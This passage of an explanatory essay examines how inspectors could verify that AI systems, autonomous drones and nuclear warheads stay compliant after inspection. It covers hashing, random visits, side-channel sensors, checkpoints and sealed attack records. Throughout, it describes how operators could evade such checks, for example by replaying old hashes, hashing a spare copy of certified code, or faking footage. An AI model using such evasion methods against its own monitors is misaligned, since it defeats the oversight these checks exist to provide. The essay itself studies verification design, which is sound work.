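# Verifying That an Inspected AI System Stays Compliant: Inspection, Continuous Monitoring and Design Secrets

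## Why a passed inspection does not last

Verification is how one party to an agreement finds out whether another party is keeping it. The word comes from arms control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on satellites, radar and electronic surveillance to watch each other's forces, and from the late 1980s they also sent inspectors to each other's missile sites under their treaties. Researchers now study how to do something similar for artificial intelligence. A government might promise that no AI will decide when its drones fire, or that it will release only models that have passed agreed safety tests, and other governments would want to check.

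The *operator* runs the AI system and wants to protect its design secrets: the source code, the trained model, the data and the methods behind it. The *inspector* wants to know whether the system complies, without taking the operator's word for it. A *one-off inspection* can establish compliance only at the moment it takes place. If the system passes, its *certified state* is the condition in which the inspector found it and in which the operator has promised to keep it.

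Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a brief mostly about military drones, pointed out that an operator can change a system's software immediately after it passes inspection, giving AI control of a function that the inspector had just found was not under AI control. An inspection therefore gives certainty only for the very short term. Mittelsteadt called the remedy *sustained verification*, meaning any way of confirming after an inspection, at intervals or continuously, that the system is still in its certified state.

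Older arms control could rely on hardware being slow to build. A banned missile needs a factory, a launcher and a crew, any of which a satellite may photograph, but a software update needs none of these. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pointed out that developing a harmful model in a data centre takes the same chips as developing a useful one, and that the two projects differ at most in their code and data. Shavit compared this with uranium, where the same types of centrifuge make reactor fuel and bomb material, depending on how long they run and in what configuration.

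Even with missiles, an inspection finding can go out of date. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. The two sides destroyed the last of those missiles in 1991, and on-site inspections ended in May 2001, but the treaty ran until 2019. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the years without inspections left the treaty open to violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that in March 2017 the vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed that Russia had begun to deploy a new cruise missile in breach of the treaty. Nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught it. The inspectors correctly found in 1991 that the banned missiles were gone, but that finding was not evidence of compliance in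 2017.

### Same code, same behaviour, same use

An AI model consists of ordinary program code and *weights*, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine the model's output for a given input. *Training* sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them on example data. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or recognise an object in a picture. "Still in its certified state" can therefore mean at least three things: the code and weights are unchanged, the system behaves as it did before, or the operator uses it only for permitted work.

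Identity is the easiest to define, because an inspector can check it with a *cryptographic hash*. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. In Mittelsteadt's example, the common function SHA-256 condenses the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find a second text with the same string. An inspector can therefore take home a program's hash without the program itself, then compute the hash again on the next visit and compare the two.

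In ordinary situations, one of the three meanings can hold while another does not. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer customers' questions. The model's code and weights match the stored hash, but the operator has rewritten the standing instructions that the program puts in front of every question, which are in a text file that nobody hashed. The system now behaves differently even though the model is identical.

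The operator might instead leave the instructions alone and round the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper chips. The model may well give the same answer as before to every question the inspector can think of, but the hash of its weights will be completely different.

The use of an AI system can change even when the system does not. An image recogniser certified for counting lorries on motorways will count them just as well in photographs of an army depot. Hashing the recogniser or testing its accuracy would not reveal the new use, because the recogniser has not changed.

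An agreement has to specify which of these it protects, since a check on one may be useless for another. It also has to specify which machines it covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates verifying that *declared* uses of AI computing power comply from verifying that there are no *undeclared* ones. An operator can keep the certified system compliant and still run a forbidden one in a building the inspector doesn't know about. Sustained verification covers only the system the inspector already knows about, so finding that building depends on satellites, customs records and informants.

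### How much a return visit can catch

The obvious response is to inspect again. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes periodic inspections of data centres from continuous monitoring, with inspectors on the premises at all times, and from challenge inspections, which an inspector can call at short notice on suspicion. A software change may not raise the suspicion needed to call a challenge inspection.

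If inspectors make one scheduled visit a year, an operator can install a forbidden version of the software the day after a visit, run it for 364 days, and reinstall the certified version the night before the next visit.

Random visits do better. Suppose that they occur independently, at a steady average rate of *r* a year, and that the operator gets no warning. The chance that at least one visit falls within a violation lasting *t* days is then 1 − exp(−*r* × *t*/365). For an average of four visits a year and a violation of 30 days, this is 1 − exp(−4 × 30/365), or about 28%, so inspectors would miss nearly three in four such violations.

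| Average number of random visits a year | Chance that a visit coincides with a 30-day violation | Chance that a visit coincides with a one-day violation | Average wait for the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.3% | 365 days |
| 4 | 28% | 1% | 91 days |
| 12 | 63% | 3% | 30 days |
| 52 | 99% | 13% | 7 days |

Weekly surprise visits would make a month-long violation very risky, but they would still miss seven out of eight day-long violations. Even when a visit coincides with a violation, the inspector must look at the right machine and find traces on it.

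New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that entered into force in 2011, worked with much lower odds. It allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, and the Congressional Research Service put the number of Russian facilities open to them at perhaps 34. If inspectors had spread their visits evenly, each facility would have been visited about every 23 months, and a 30-day violation there would have coincided with a visit about 4% of the time. This was tolerable for warheads because an extra warhead is of military use only while it sits on its missile. A cheater therefore has to leave it there for months and face repeated visits, whereas a forbidden computation may need to run only once.

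Records can let an inspector detect a violation after it has ended. Shavit proposed that the firmware of AI chips, the low-level software built into them, should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a transcript of each training run, and the inspector would later check that the training described in the transcript produces the snapshot. If snapshots survive for 180 days, for example, inspectors could discover a 30-day violation for 210 days after it began. With random visits averaging four a year, the chance of at least one visit in that period is about 90%. This figure assumes that the inspector examines the right chips and that the operator cannot switch off or falsify the log. Those are strong assumptions if the operator has the resources of a state.

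*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI is relatively easy to monitor, because most of the important changes come with a new generation of models every one to two years and few come with small releases. That may help an inspector whose agreement covers the training of new models. It helps less when the agreement covers what an existing system may do, since an operator can change the system's instructions, permissions or data at any time between generations.

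### In time to respond

No inspector will catch everything, and arms-control officials never claimed otherwise. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence who helped to negotiate arms treaties in the Reagan years. He considered verification effective if one side can detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. Defending the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence". The Reagan administration had introduced "effective" verification as a stricter successor to the "adequate" verification of the 1970s. It was also supposed to catch violations that had no military significance but called for a political response. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two standards were much the same in practice.

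Nitze's standard concerns the delay between a change and its discovery, and the acceptable delay depends on the violation. Wasil and colleagues ask for detection before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. With random visits averaging four a year, a permanent change goes undiscovered for three months on average, and for more than six months in about one case in seven. A three-month delay is acceptable if the operator needs two years to turn a forbidden training run into a weapon. But if the violation is copying a dangerous model out of a guarded building, even three hours may be too long, because no response can recover the weights. Shavit warns that others can from then on copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

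One way a check can go wrong is a *missed violation*, where the operator breaks the agreement and the inspector does not notice. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) observed that this can be worse than having no treaty, because a government that wrongly believes a threat has gone is unlikely to look for other ways to reduce it. The low chance of detection may also tempt the other side to cheat. But a check that would probably miss a violation can still prevent one. Mittelsteadt counts deterrence as a second goal of verification, and a check serves it whenever a potential cheater cannot be sure of escaping detection.

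The second error is the *false alarm*, where the check signals a change although the operator has done nothing wrong. The rounded weights in the example above would cause one, and so would a routine security patch. False alarms hardly matter when visits are rare, but they add up under continuous monitoring. A sensor that checks every hour and wrongly reports a change in one check out of a thousand will raise about nine false alarms a year. Each one requires an explanation or a fresh inspection, which takes the operator's time and may reveal some secrets. After the first few, the inspector may also start to dismiss alarms without investigating them, and so miss a real violation.

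### Looking inside and watching from outside

What closes the gaps between visits is equipment that stays behind, and most of the proposals fall into two families. *Code-access tools* must read, hash or run the system's software or weights, even if the inspector never sees them. *External monitors* observe the system from outside, through its emissions, its power supply, its network traffic or its answers. (Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, interviews and espionage, which need no equipment, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know of the violation and how well they keep quiet.)

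A code-access tool can in principle establish whether the code in service is identical to the code that passed the evaluation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the model in a protected area of the chip that accepts only software both sides have approved, and checking there that the code and weights match those evaluated. The inspector would not see the weights, but the operator would have to trust that the protection holds. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current chips could keep such secrets from every state.

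The strongest protection in theory is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could prove to an inspector that the model with a given hash scored below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous knowledge, without revealing anything else about the weights. Writers on AI treaties often use the term more loosely; Scher and Thiergart apply it to any access that leaks no sensitive information. In 2023 Shavit judged that strict cryptographic methods were highly inefficient and could not yet handle the training of the most advanced models.

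External monitors mostly rely on *side channels*, information that leaks from a computer's physical behaviour. A chip draws more current while it multiplies large tables of numbers than while it waits for data, so its power consumption over time roughly shows what it is doing. Spies have long used such leaks to steal secrets, but an inspector can use them just to record a *baseline* of the system's normal pattern and look for departures from it. Nuclear arms control also uses baselines. According to a working paper from the Deep Cuts project, without an agreed starting count it could be very difficult to establish any later one.

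These monitors give only vague information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a power meter can show how much energy a chip uses but not what it is computing. A one-off inspection can help. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power, but think it may become feasible if the operator briefly grants access to the code, because the inspector can then record the measurements each permitted task produces. Later readings can be compared with this baseline to check whether the inspection's finding still holds. Nuclear inspectors call a similar aim "continuity of knowledge".

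Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that engineers had still to build or stress-test many of these technologies, and that operators could probably get around the chip-based and external ones until research had made substantial progress. It is all the more useful to put the same four questions to each scheme:

- What did the inspector certify: the code and weights, the behaviour or the use?
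- What does the inspector check afterwards, and how often?
- What does the inspector learn about the design along the way, including things the operator never meant to show?
- How does the check fail? That is, what could the operator change without setting it off, and what harmless event would set it off anyway?

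## A military drone inspected for AI control of its weapons

Suppose a treaty lets armed drones carry AI for navigation and other tasks but requires a human to make every decision to fire. An inspector has to find out whether a drone could fire without a human. Mittelsteadt used this case to illustrate how an inspector could check a weapon for AI control without seeing all of its software. Looking at the aircraft will not help much, since a drone that a pilot controls by radio can look the same as one that picks its own targets. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that lethal autonomy might be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely.

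No military is likely to let an inspector read all of the drone's software, which in principle would show whether AI controls the weapons. The inspector might not understand the software anyway, because machine learning produces programs that even good engineers cannot decipher. If the inspector reads only some of the code, an AI program that controls the weapons could be hidden in the rest. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes checking whether any hidden program could control the weapons, rather than looking for hidden AI.

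### What the inspector sees

A drone's operating system coordinates many software subsystems, such as navigation, communications, fuel management, targeting and weapons release. Mittelsteadt divides these subsystems into *verification zones*, which the operator opens to the inspector, and *quarantine zones*, which stay closed and which the inspector assumes contain AI. The operator therefore doesn't have to prove anything about the closed subsystems, and the inspector only has to know what they can send to the open ones.

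On the drone, the weapons-release subsystem would be a verification zone and fuel management a quarantine zone. The inspector reads the weapons-release code to check that it contains no AI, then traces every route by which an instruction can reach it. The inspector can certify the drone if the command to fire can come only from open subsystems that lead back to a human, but not if it can come from a closed subsystem, where an AI might be sending it.

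If no wire or radio link connects the weapons to the subsystem that contains the AI, an arrangement called an air gap, the AI cannot fire them. But the weapons need some outside connection so that a human can fire them. For this connection, Mittelsteadt proposes a *verification checkpoint*, an interface through which all instructions to the weapons must pass and which blocks any from an unauthorised source. Its code could be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand. The inspection would then cover only the checkpoint and the subsystem behind it, instead of the entire drone.

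Cryptography could let the human's command travel through closed subsystems. If the pilot's console signs each command digitally with a secret key that exists nowhere else, the drone's secret radio system can carry the command to the checkpoint but cannot forge one. The console would have to be a verification zone too, because an AI program running on it could use the key as easily as a pilot could.

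Mittelsteadt also describes a mixed version, the *centaur checkpoint*, which allows different commands from different sources. A navigation AI might be allowed to send coordinates to the weapons subsystem but not the instruction "fire".

The operating system is a harder problem. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep it secret and would accept it as a black box. But on an ordinary computer, the operating system can change the memory of any program it runs, including a checkpoint. By Mittelsteadt's own rule, weapons code that runs under a secret operating system therefore counts as controllable from a quarantine zone. The weapons subsystem and its checkpoint would probably need a separate processor, with simple control software that the inspector can read.

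Few existing drones are likely to be built this way. Mittelsteadt concedes that current drones' subsystems may be too interconnected to separate, that a checkpoint could slow a system down, and that whatever an inspector learns about the open code could also help an attacker. The zones would have to be designed into new drones, and the operator would keep its most secret technology out of the parts it has to show. That could take many years. For comparison, the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and, when Mittelsteadt wrote in 2021, aimed to finish destroying its chemical weapons by 2023.

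An inspector could also check the hardware for AI chips, processors that specialise in the calculations AI needs. This would reveal less of the design than reading the code. If the weapons subsystem has no such chip, and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. However, Mittelsteadt notes that ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt's caution seems better founded, especially for the cheap drones that Russia and Ukraine have fielded by the million. In either account, finding a chip proves little, because it may only help to steer a weapon towards a target that a person chose. Mittelsteadt would search for chips first, to decide which systems need a closer look.

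### Hashing the code and comparing later

Mittelsteadt describes three tools for verifying that the drone stays compliant after it passes inspection. The first is to store a hash of the code, then use equipment that reads the code on each later visit to compute a new hash and compare the two.

Mittelsteadt would let the inspector hash either the whole system or just a verification zone. A hash of the whole system changes with every improvement to the navigation software, so it would produce constant false alarms and show the inspector how often the operator updates its drones. If the hash covers only the weapons zone and the checkpoint, the operator can change everything else freely. This is safe as long as the checkpoint works, since the inspector has assumed from the start that the closed zones contain AI.

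The inspector must also check that the code being hashed comes from the program they inspected. People write programs in a readable language, and a compiler translates them into the machine code that the processor runs. If the inspector reads the readable version and then hashes whatever is on the drone, the hashed code could have come from a different program. Somebody has to compile the inspected code in the inspector's presence and confirm that the result is what the drone runs.

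A hash normally reveals nothing about the code, but very short files are an exception. If a hashed file contains only the weapon's maximum firing range, in whole metres up to 10,000, an inspector could hash all 10,000 possible files in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it.

Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the drone with a "hashing device" that occasionally hashes the code and broadcasts the result to an observer, so that inspectors don't have to wait for the next visit. Nobody had built one, and Mittelsteadt admits that it would be somewhat invasive. How much it would catch depends on how often it runs. If it hashes at random moments, on average once an hour, a two-hour flight with forbidden code would go undetected about 14% of the time. With surprise visits averaging one a week,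 the same flight would go undetected almost every time. But a drone that broadcasts during a war gives away its position, so a military would probably want the device to store its results until the drone is back at base, or not broadcast at all.

Mittelsteadt concedes that if somebody broke the hash function, an operator could write a forbidden program with the same hash as the certified one. Because the operator also writes the certified program, it could prepare a matching pair before the inspection, which is easier than imitating a program that already exists. Cryptographers have produced such pairs for older hash functions, including SHA-1, but not for SHA-256. Mittelsteadt considers the scenario immensely improbable, and points out that nobody has broken SHA-256 even though Bitcoin uses it and anyone who broke it could make a fortune.

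### Storing a scrambled copy

*Obfuscation* scrambles a program so that people cannot understand it but it still does the same thing. The operator could give the inspector an obfuscated copy of the weapons code, and on later visits the inspector would compare this copy with the code on the drone, character by character. Because the inspector compares code rather than hashes, it would not matter if two programs had the same hash. The drone would have to run the obfuscated version, since scrambling the same program again may give a different result.

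This reveals much more than hashing does. According to Mittelsteadt, an inspector could learn something about the code's structure and find out what the program does, if not how. The inspector's government could also search the code for vulnerabilities. Its engineers could run the copy in a laboratory until they found, say, a radio message that stops the weapon from firing. The scrambling may also be easy to undo. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that the best scrambling techniques of the time could be undone in about a day's work.

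With a working copy, the inspector can later test what the checkpoint does with an unusual instruction, which is impossible with a hash. But this advantage hardly justifies the risk, because obfuscation requires the operator to hand over the program, and the attack on the hash function that it protects against is very unlikely to succeed. Mittelsteadt also judges obfuscation, in its current state, to be less secure than hashing.

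### Attaching a sensor

Mittelsteadt's last tool monitors the drone's electromagnetic radiation rather than its code. Electronic circuits give off weak electromagnetic radiation, known as *Van Eck radiation*, in patterns that depend on the instructions they are carrying out. After the inspection, the operator would let the inspector attach a sensor to the drone, and engineers would record a baseline "dictionary" of the patterns that the certified software produces. If the sensor later picked up a pattern that was not in the dictionary, it would alert the inspectors, who would come back to find out why.

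The sensor needs no access to the code, but it must sit inside any shielding that would block the radiation. It may pick up fragments of the machine code, though Mittelsteadt expects these to be badly garbled, because a computer runs several programs at once and different processors use different instructions. The sensor would still pick up enough to detect a change, but too little to reconstruct the design. Mittelsteadt bases this optimism on a DARPA-funded project that detected malware from such emissions more than 99% of the time, though the project did not test for AI control of a weapon.

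Mittelsteadt concedes that circuits' emissions change as they age, and that power lines, radar jammers and other stray fields can interfere with the sensor's readings. A military drone is especially likely to encounter a jammer. Deep-learning software causes further problems because it processes varied data and may change itself. Mittelsteadt replies that the sensor does not have to prove a violation, because a suspicious reading only leads to another inspection. However, inspecting a drone at war may be impossible until the fighting ends.

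The sensor also fits badly with the division into zones. If it picks up emissions from the whole drone, a harmless update to a closed navigation system may set it off, and the operator then has to explain a change that the treaty permits. It could also miss a forbidden function that is present but idle. Code added for autonomous attack may give off an unfamiliar pattern only when it runs, which could be during the attack.

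### A learning drone, new targets and a false hash

Some drones would be difficult to monitor with any of these tools. For example, a drone's target-recognition software might keep learning and adjust its weights after every flight. A hash that covers the weights would then change after every flight, so the alarm would go off even if no one had tampered with the software. If the inspector excludes the weights, the operator can replace them with any others without changing the hash.

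The operator can put the learning software in a quarantine zone, where it may change freely, while the weapons still accept the command to fire only from a human. The certificate remains valid because it never covered the learning software, but for the same reason it gives no assurance about which targets that software proposes. To cover those as well, a treaty could forbid learning during operations, so that the weights stay fixed between updates, and require a new certificate for each update. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, partly addresses this. It calls for states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.

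New targeting data can weaken human control of a drone's weapons even if no program changes. A drone needs new maps, areas and target lists for each mission, so an inspector cannot expect the data's hash to stay the same. Suppose a centaur checkpoint lets an AI propose coordinates, and an officer then sends the command to fire. On Monday the AI proposes one target an hour, and the officer studies each image. On Tuesday the operator loads a longer target list, the AI proposes a target every ten seconds, and the officer approves all of them. The code and its hash are the same on both days, and every command comes from a human console, but it is doubtful whether the officer is really making the decisions to fire on Tuesday.

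The treaty has to specify what counts as a human decision, and a better sensor would not solve that problem. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, found the same gap in the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. It required a human operator to "select" the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon but did not make clear whether the operator had to point at each target or could just say "Go" to a group. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a much stricter rule, under which a commander would have to hold fire without enough information to judge the target independently of the machine's assessment. Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, doubts that anyone can draw a workable line between permitted and forbidden weapons.

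A related problem is easier to fix. If a setting that allows the drone to fire by itself is in the mission data, the operator can switch it on without changing the hashed code. The treaty could require all such permissions to be in the code that the inspector hashes. The checkpoint would then accept mission data only in a fixed format that has no field for a permission.

The most serious difficulty is that an operator who controls the hashing device can cheat far more easily than by breaking the mathematics, which is the attack Mittelsteadt worries about. The device can rebroadcast the old hash whatever the drone is running. The inspector can prevent this by sending a new random number each time and asking for a hash of the number and the code together, which nobody could have recorded in advance. The operator could still keep an untouched copy of the certified code in spare memory and have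 the device hash that copy while the drone runs something else.

The inspector therefore needs to know that the device reads the memory the drone runs from, and that nobody has tampered with the device. Building the device themselves would give the inspector that assurance, but the operator would then have to trust foreign equipment with its weapons code. The same problem arises with a hash taken in person, because one side has to supply the equipment that reads the code. The two sides could build the device together and seal it, or use a chip that measures its own software and signs the result. In either case, the inspector can rely on a matching hash only as far as they can trust the hardware.

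### Sealed records of each attack

Eight years before Mittelsteadt's brief, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking what a weapon did instead of what its software could do. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban autonomous weapons. They thought making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software, and that verifying that no such option existed was "virtually impossible". Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concluded that it may be impractical to verify that a weapon has no autonomy, but possible to verify that a human was involved in each use of force.

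They proposed the following procedure for a remotely operated weapon:

1. The control console records the moments before and during an attack. The record contains what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A sealed device on the console stores a hash of it, together with the time of the command to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software are open for anyone to examine. The hash and the time form a *use-of-force identifier*.
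3. A second glass box, on the weapon, records when it fired and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console sends its identifier to this box immediately after the attack.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the identifiers.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the stored hash.

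Comparing the times on the two clocks provides a further check. If the console issued the command at 14:03:07 and the weapon fired at 14:03:09, the command may have caused the shot, but it cannot have caused a shot fired at 14:03:05. If the weapon's box contains no identifier from the console, nothing in it shows that the two were in contact.

Many drones are built to crash into their targets, which would destroy the second box. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that such a weapon should send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that the station should store both hashes. The treaty organisation could investigate attacks picked at random or those that raise doubts, such as when a weapon reacts suspiciously fast or a swarm splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control.

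This would work for both the learning drone and the new target list, because it does not depend on what the software is or whether it has changed. In the Tuesday example, the records would show an officer approving a target every ten seconds, and the treaty organisation could judge whether that was a human decision. The state reveals no code, though the video may show how good its cameras are and how its crews work. To limit the damage, Altmann would have the organisation wait until the material no longer matters to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year.

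Stolen identifiers might well be a little more useful to an enemy than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. They write that a thief who stole the database would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but each one comes with a time, so a list of identifiers from a console would show how many attacks its crew carried out and when.

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record shows what really happened. An operator could have software choose the target and a soldier press the button for the camera, or could prepare false footage in advance. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that the ways to cheat still needed systematic study. The simplest way would be to use an unregistered weapon with no glass box.

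Evidence from the battlefield might expose some of this. Kallenborn proposes collecting drones that have been shot down and examining their parts and stored data. A drone with no means of receiving commands, for instance, very probably operated by itself. Investigators do not need the operator's permission, but a military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself. Kallenborn does not expect forensics alone to solve the problem.

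Records also come too late to stop a violation. An army that switches its drones to autonomous attack on the first day of a war might win before anyone asks to see a video, so the scheme doesn't meet Nitze's demand for detection in time to respond. Gubrud relies on deterrence, arguing that the prospect of exposure should be enough to keep states from using such weapons. That may work for a government that cares about its reputation after the war, but perhaps less well for one that fears defeat. Mittelsteadt's checks at least have a chance of finding forbidden software before a drone uses it to attack. The two approaches could also be combined, since inspectors who come to collect identifiers could hash the checkpoint code on the same visit.

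### Where the treaty talks stand

No treaty on autonomous weapons requires any of this yet. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to spend two more years working on a possible accord, but without a commitment to binding rules. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Verification has hardly featured in the talks. The expert group's draft of December 2025 provided for no international inspections and asked only that states have "internal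 mechanisms" to investigate incidents. The version the group adopted in September 2026 was weaker in other respects. It still affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer refers to traceability or to the design and development of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats also removed a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. A treaty without verification would not be unusual. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers although nobody checks. But Gubrud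 and Altmann also thought that some autonomous weapons could be so important militarily that there would be a significant risk of states preparing them in secret.

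## Nuclear warheads checked without revealing their design

Since the 1980s, weapons laboratories have worked on how to show a foreign inspector that an object is a nuclear warhead without showing how to build one, which is a harder version of the drone problem. Treaties between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count, and assigning an agreed number of warheads to each. In *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Yan and Glaser (2015) expect that future treaties may limit all warheads, including those in storage.

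An inspector would then have to check whether a closed container holds a real warhead. Otherwise, the operator could hand over fakes for dismantling and keep the real weapons. But the operator can't just open the container, because the design is highly secret and could help another country build a bomb. Measuring the warhead's radiation would show whether it is real, but would also reveal much of the design, such as the amount of plutonium.

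### Thresholds and fingerprints

In an *attribute check*, the inspector checks whether the object has properties that both sides expect of any warhead. Russian scientists built an instrument for this with American help and demonstrated it in Sarov, Russia, in 2009. It checks that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium weighs more than 2 kilograms, and that it has less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with little plutonium-240, so a low ratio suggests that the material did not come from an ordinary power station's spent fuel.

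The inspector learns only that the object passes each threshold. The operator also knows the thresholds, and Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the operator therefore knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. Suppose each warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium, which the United States has said would hypothetically be enough for one nuclear explosive. The operator could remove 1.9 kilograms from each of three warheads, and all three would still pass the 2-kilogram threshold. The operator would then have 5.7 kilograms for a new bomb.

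Checking more attributes makes cheating harder. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a system that checked six attributes, including the plutonium's age and whether its shape was symmetrical. But each new attribute requires another agreement about what the operator is willing to reveal. Yan and Glaser found no consensus on thresholds even for basic attributes, and no broad agreement on whether to include the warhead's geometry.

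In a *template check*, an instrument records a "fingerprint" of the inspected object and compares it with that of a reference warhead of the same type. The fingerprint is usually a gamma-ray spectrum, which shows how much gamma radiation the object gives off at each energy. Uranium-235 gives off only weak gamma rays that other materials easily absorb, so some instruments fire neutrons at the object to produce a stronger signal. One such instrument correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind trial.

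Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes, and better suited to checking many warheads of the same type. Attributes suit a mixed collection. But in the 1990s most research moved from templates to attributes, partly because nobody had settled how to protect the secrets in a stored template. Encryption can hide the template from the inspector, and a hash can show that the operator has not altered it since the last visit. Comparing hashes works for checking the drone's code but not for checking a warhead, because two measurements of the same warhead always differ slightly.

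Templates also help with sustained verification because they can confirm that an object is the same one the inspector measured last year, even if nobody has shown that the reference is a real warhead. An attribute check can't do this, because any other object with enough of the right plutonium would also pass.

### A box that both sides have to trust

Both kinds of check measure secret properties, so the inspector must not see the raw data. The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a closed device that takes the full measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only a limited result, such as a green or red light.

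The two sides have to agree on the question in advance, because an inspector who can use the instrument freely could learn a lot even from a coloured light. If the instrument is accurate enough and the inspector can set a new threshold for each measurement, they could work out a mass between 0 and 4 kilograms to the nearest gram in 12 measurements by halving the range each time.

The harder problem, which also came up with the drone's hashing device, is that neither side can trust a device that the other could have altered. Glaser and colleagues distinguish two tests that the device has to pass. In *certification*, the operator makes sure that it does not reveal secrets. In *authentication*, the inspector makes sure that it works as designed and that its results are genuine. If the inspector brings the device, the operator will worry about a hidden transmitter and want to take it apart. But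 once the operator has had it alone in a workshop, the inspector has to worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake warhead. The device will probably stay with the operator between inspections, which would give the operator the last chance to alter it.

Building the device together helps, but someone could still tamper with it afterwards. Choosing a device at random helps more. Suppose the operator supplies ten identical devices, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the operator has tampered with one device, there is only a 10% chance that it is the one used for the measurement. If the operator has tampered with more than one, the inspector is certain to take at least one of them home. This works only if the inspector's engineers can recognise the tampering. They also cannot examine the device that took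 the measurement, because it may still contain secrets.

American engineers used a similar idea between 2005 and 2008, when they built an attribute system from randomly selected commercial parts. British and Norwegian researchers made their joint work easier by avoiding real weapon materials. They practised on a mock bomb called Odin, which contained radioactive cobalt and sodium instead of plutonium.

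### Finding a real warhead to start from

Even if both sides trust the device completely, a template check shows only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, every identical fake will pass and every real warhead will fail. The inspector therefore needs one object that is certainly a warhead, often called the "golden warhead". Yan and Glaser call finding one the most fundamental challenge of the template method. It is harder than building the instrument because the first template cannot be checked against an earlier one.

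The best available answer relies on the operator's interests. A country that wants its missiles to deter an attack will put real warheads on them, so the inspector can pick a deployed missile at random and use its warhead as the reference. Suppose the operator has put dummies on one missile in ten. If the inspector picks three missiles and all three warheads match, the chance that all of them are dummies is about one in a thousand. The operator would also have disarmed a tenth of its force to cheat.

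This works less well for a type of warhead that the operator keeps only in storage, because a dummy on a shelf costs it nothing. An attribute check can at least rule out an empty box. The inspector must also follow the chosen warhead from the missile to the measuring room, since the operator could swap it on the way. (The same difficulty arises with a baseline recorded from a GPU, which may already be doing forbidden work during the recording.)

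### The zero-knowledge protocol

In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a method in *Nature* meant to eliminate the information barrier by never recording the secret. It borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography but uses neutrons instead of mathematics.

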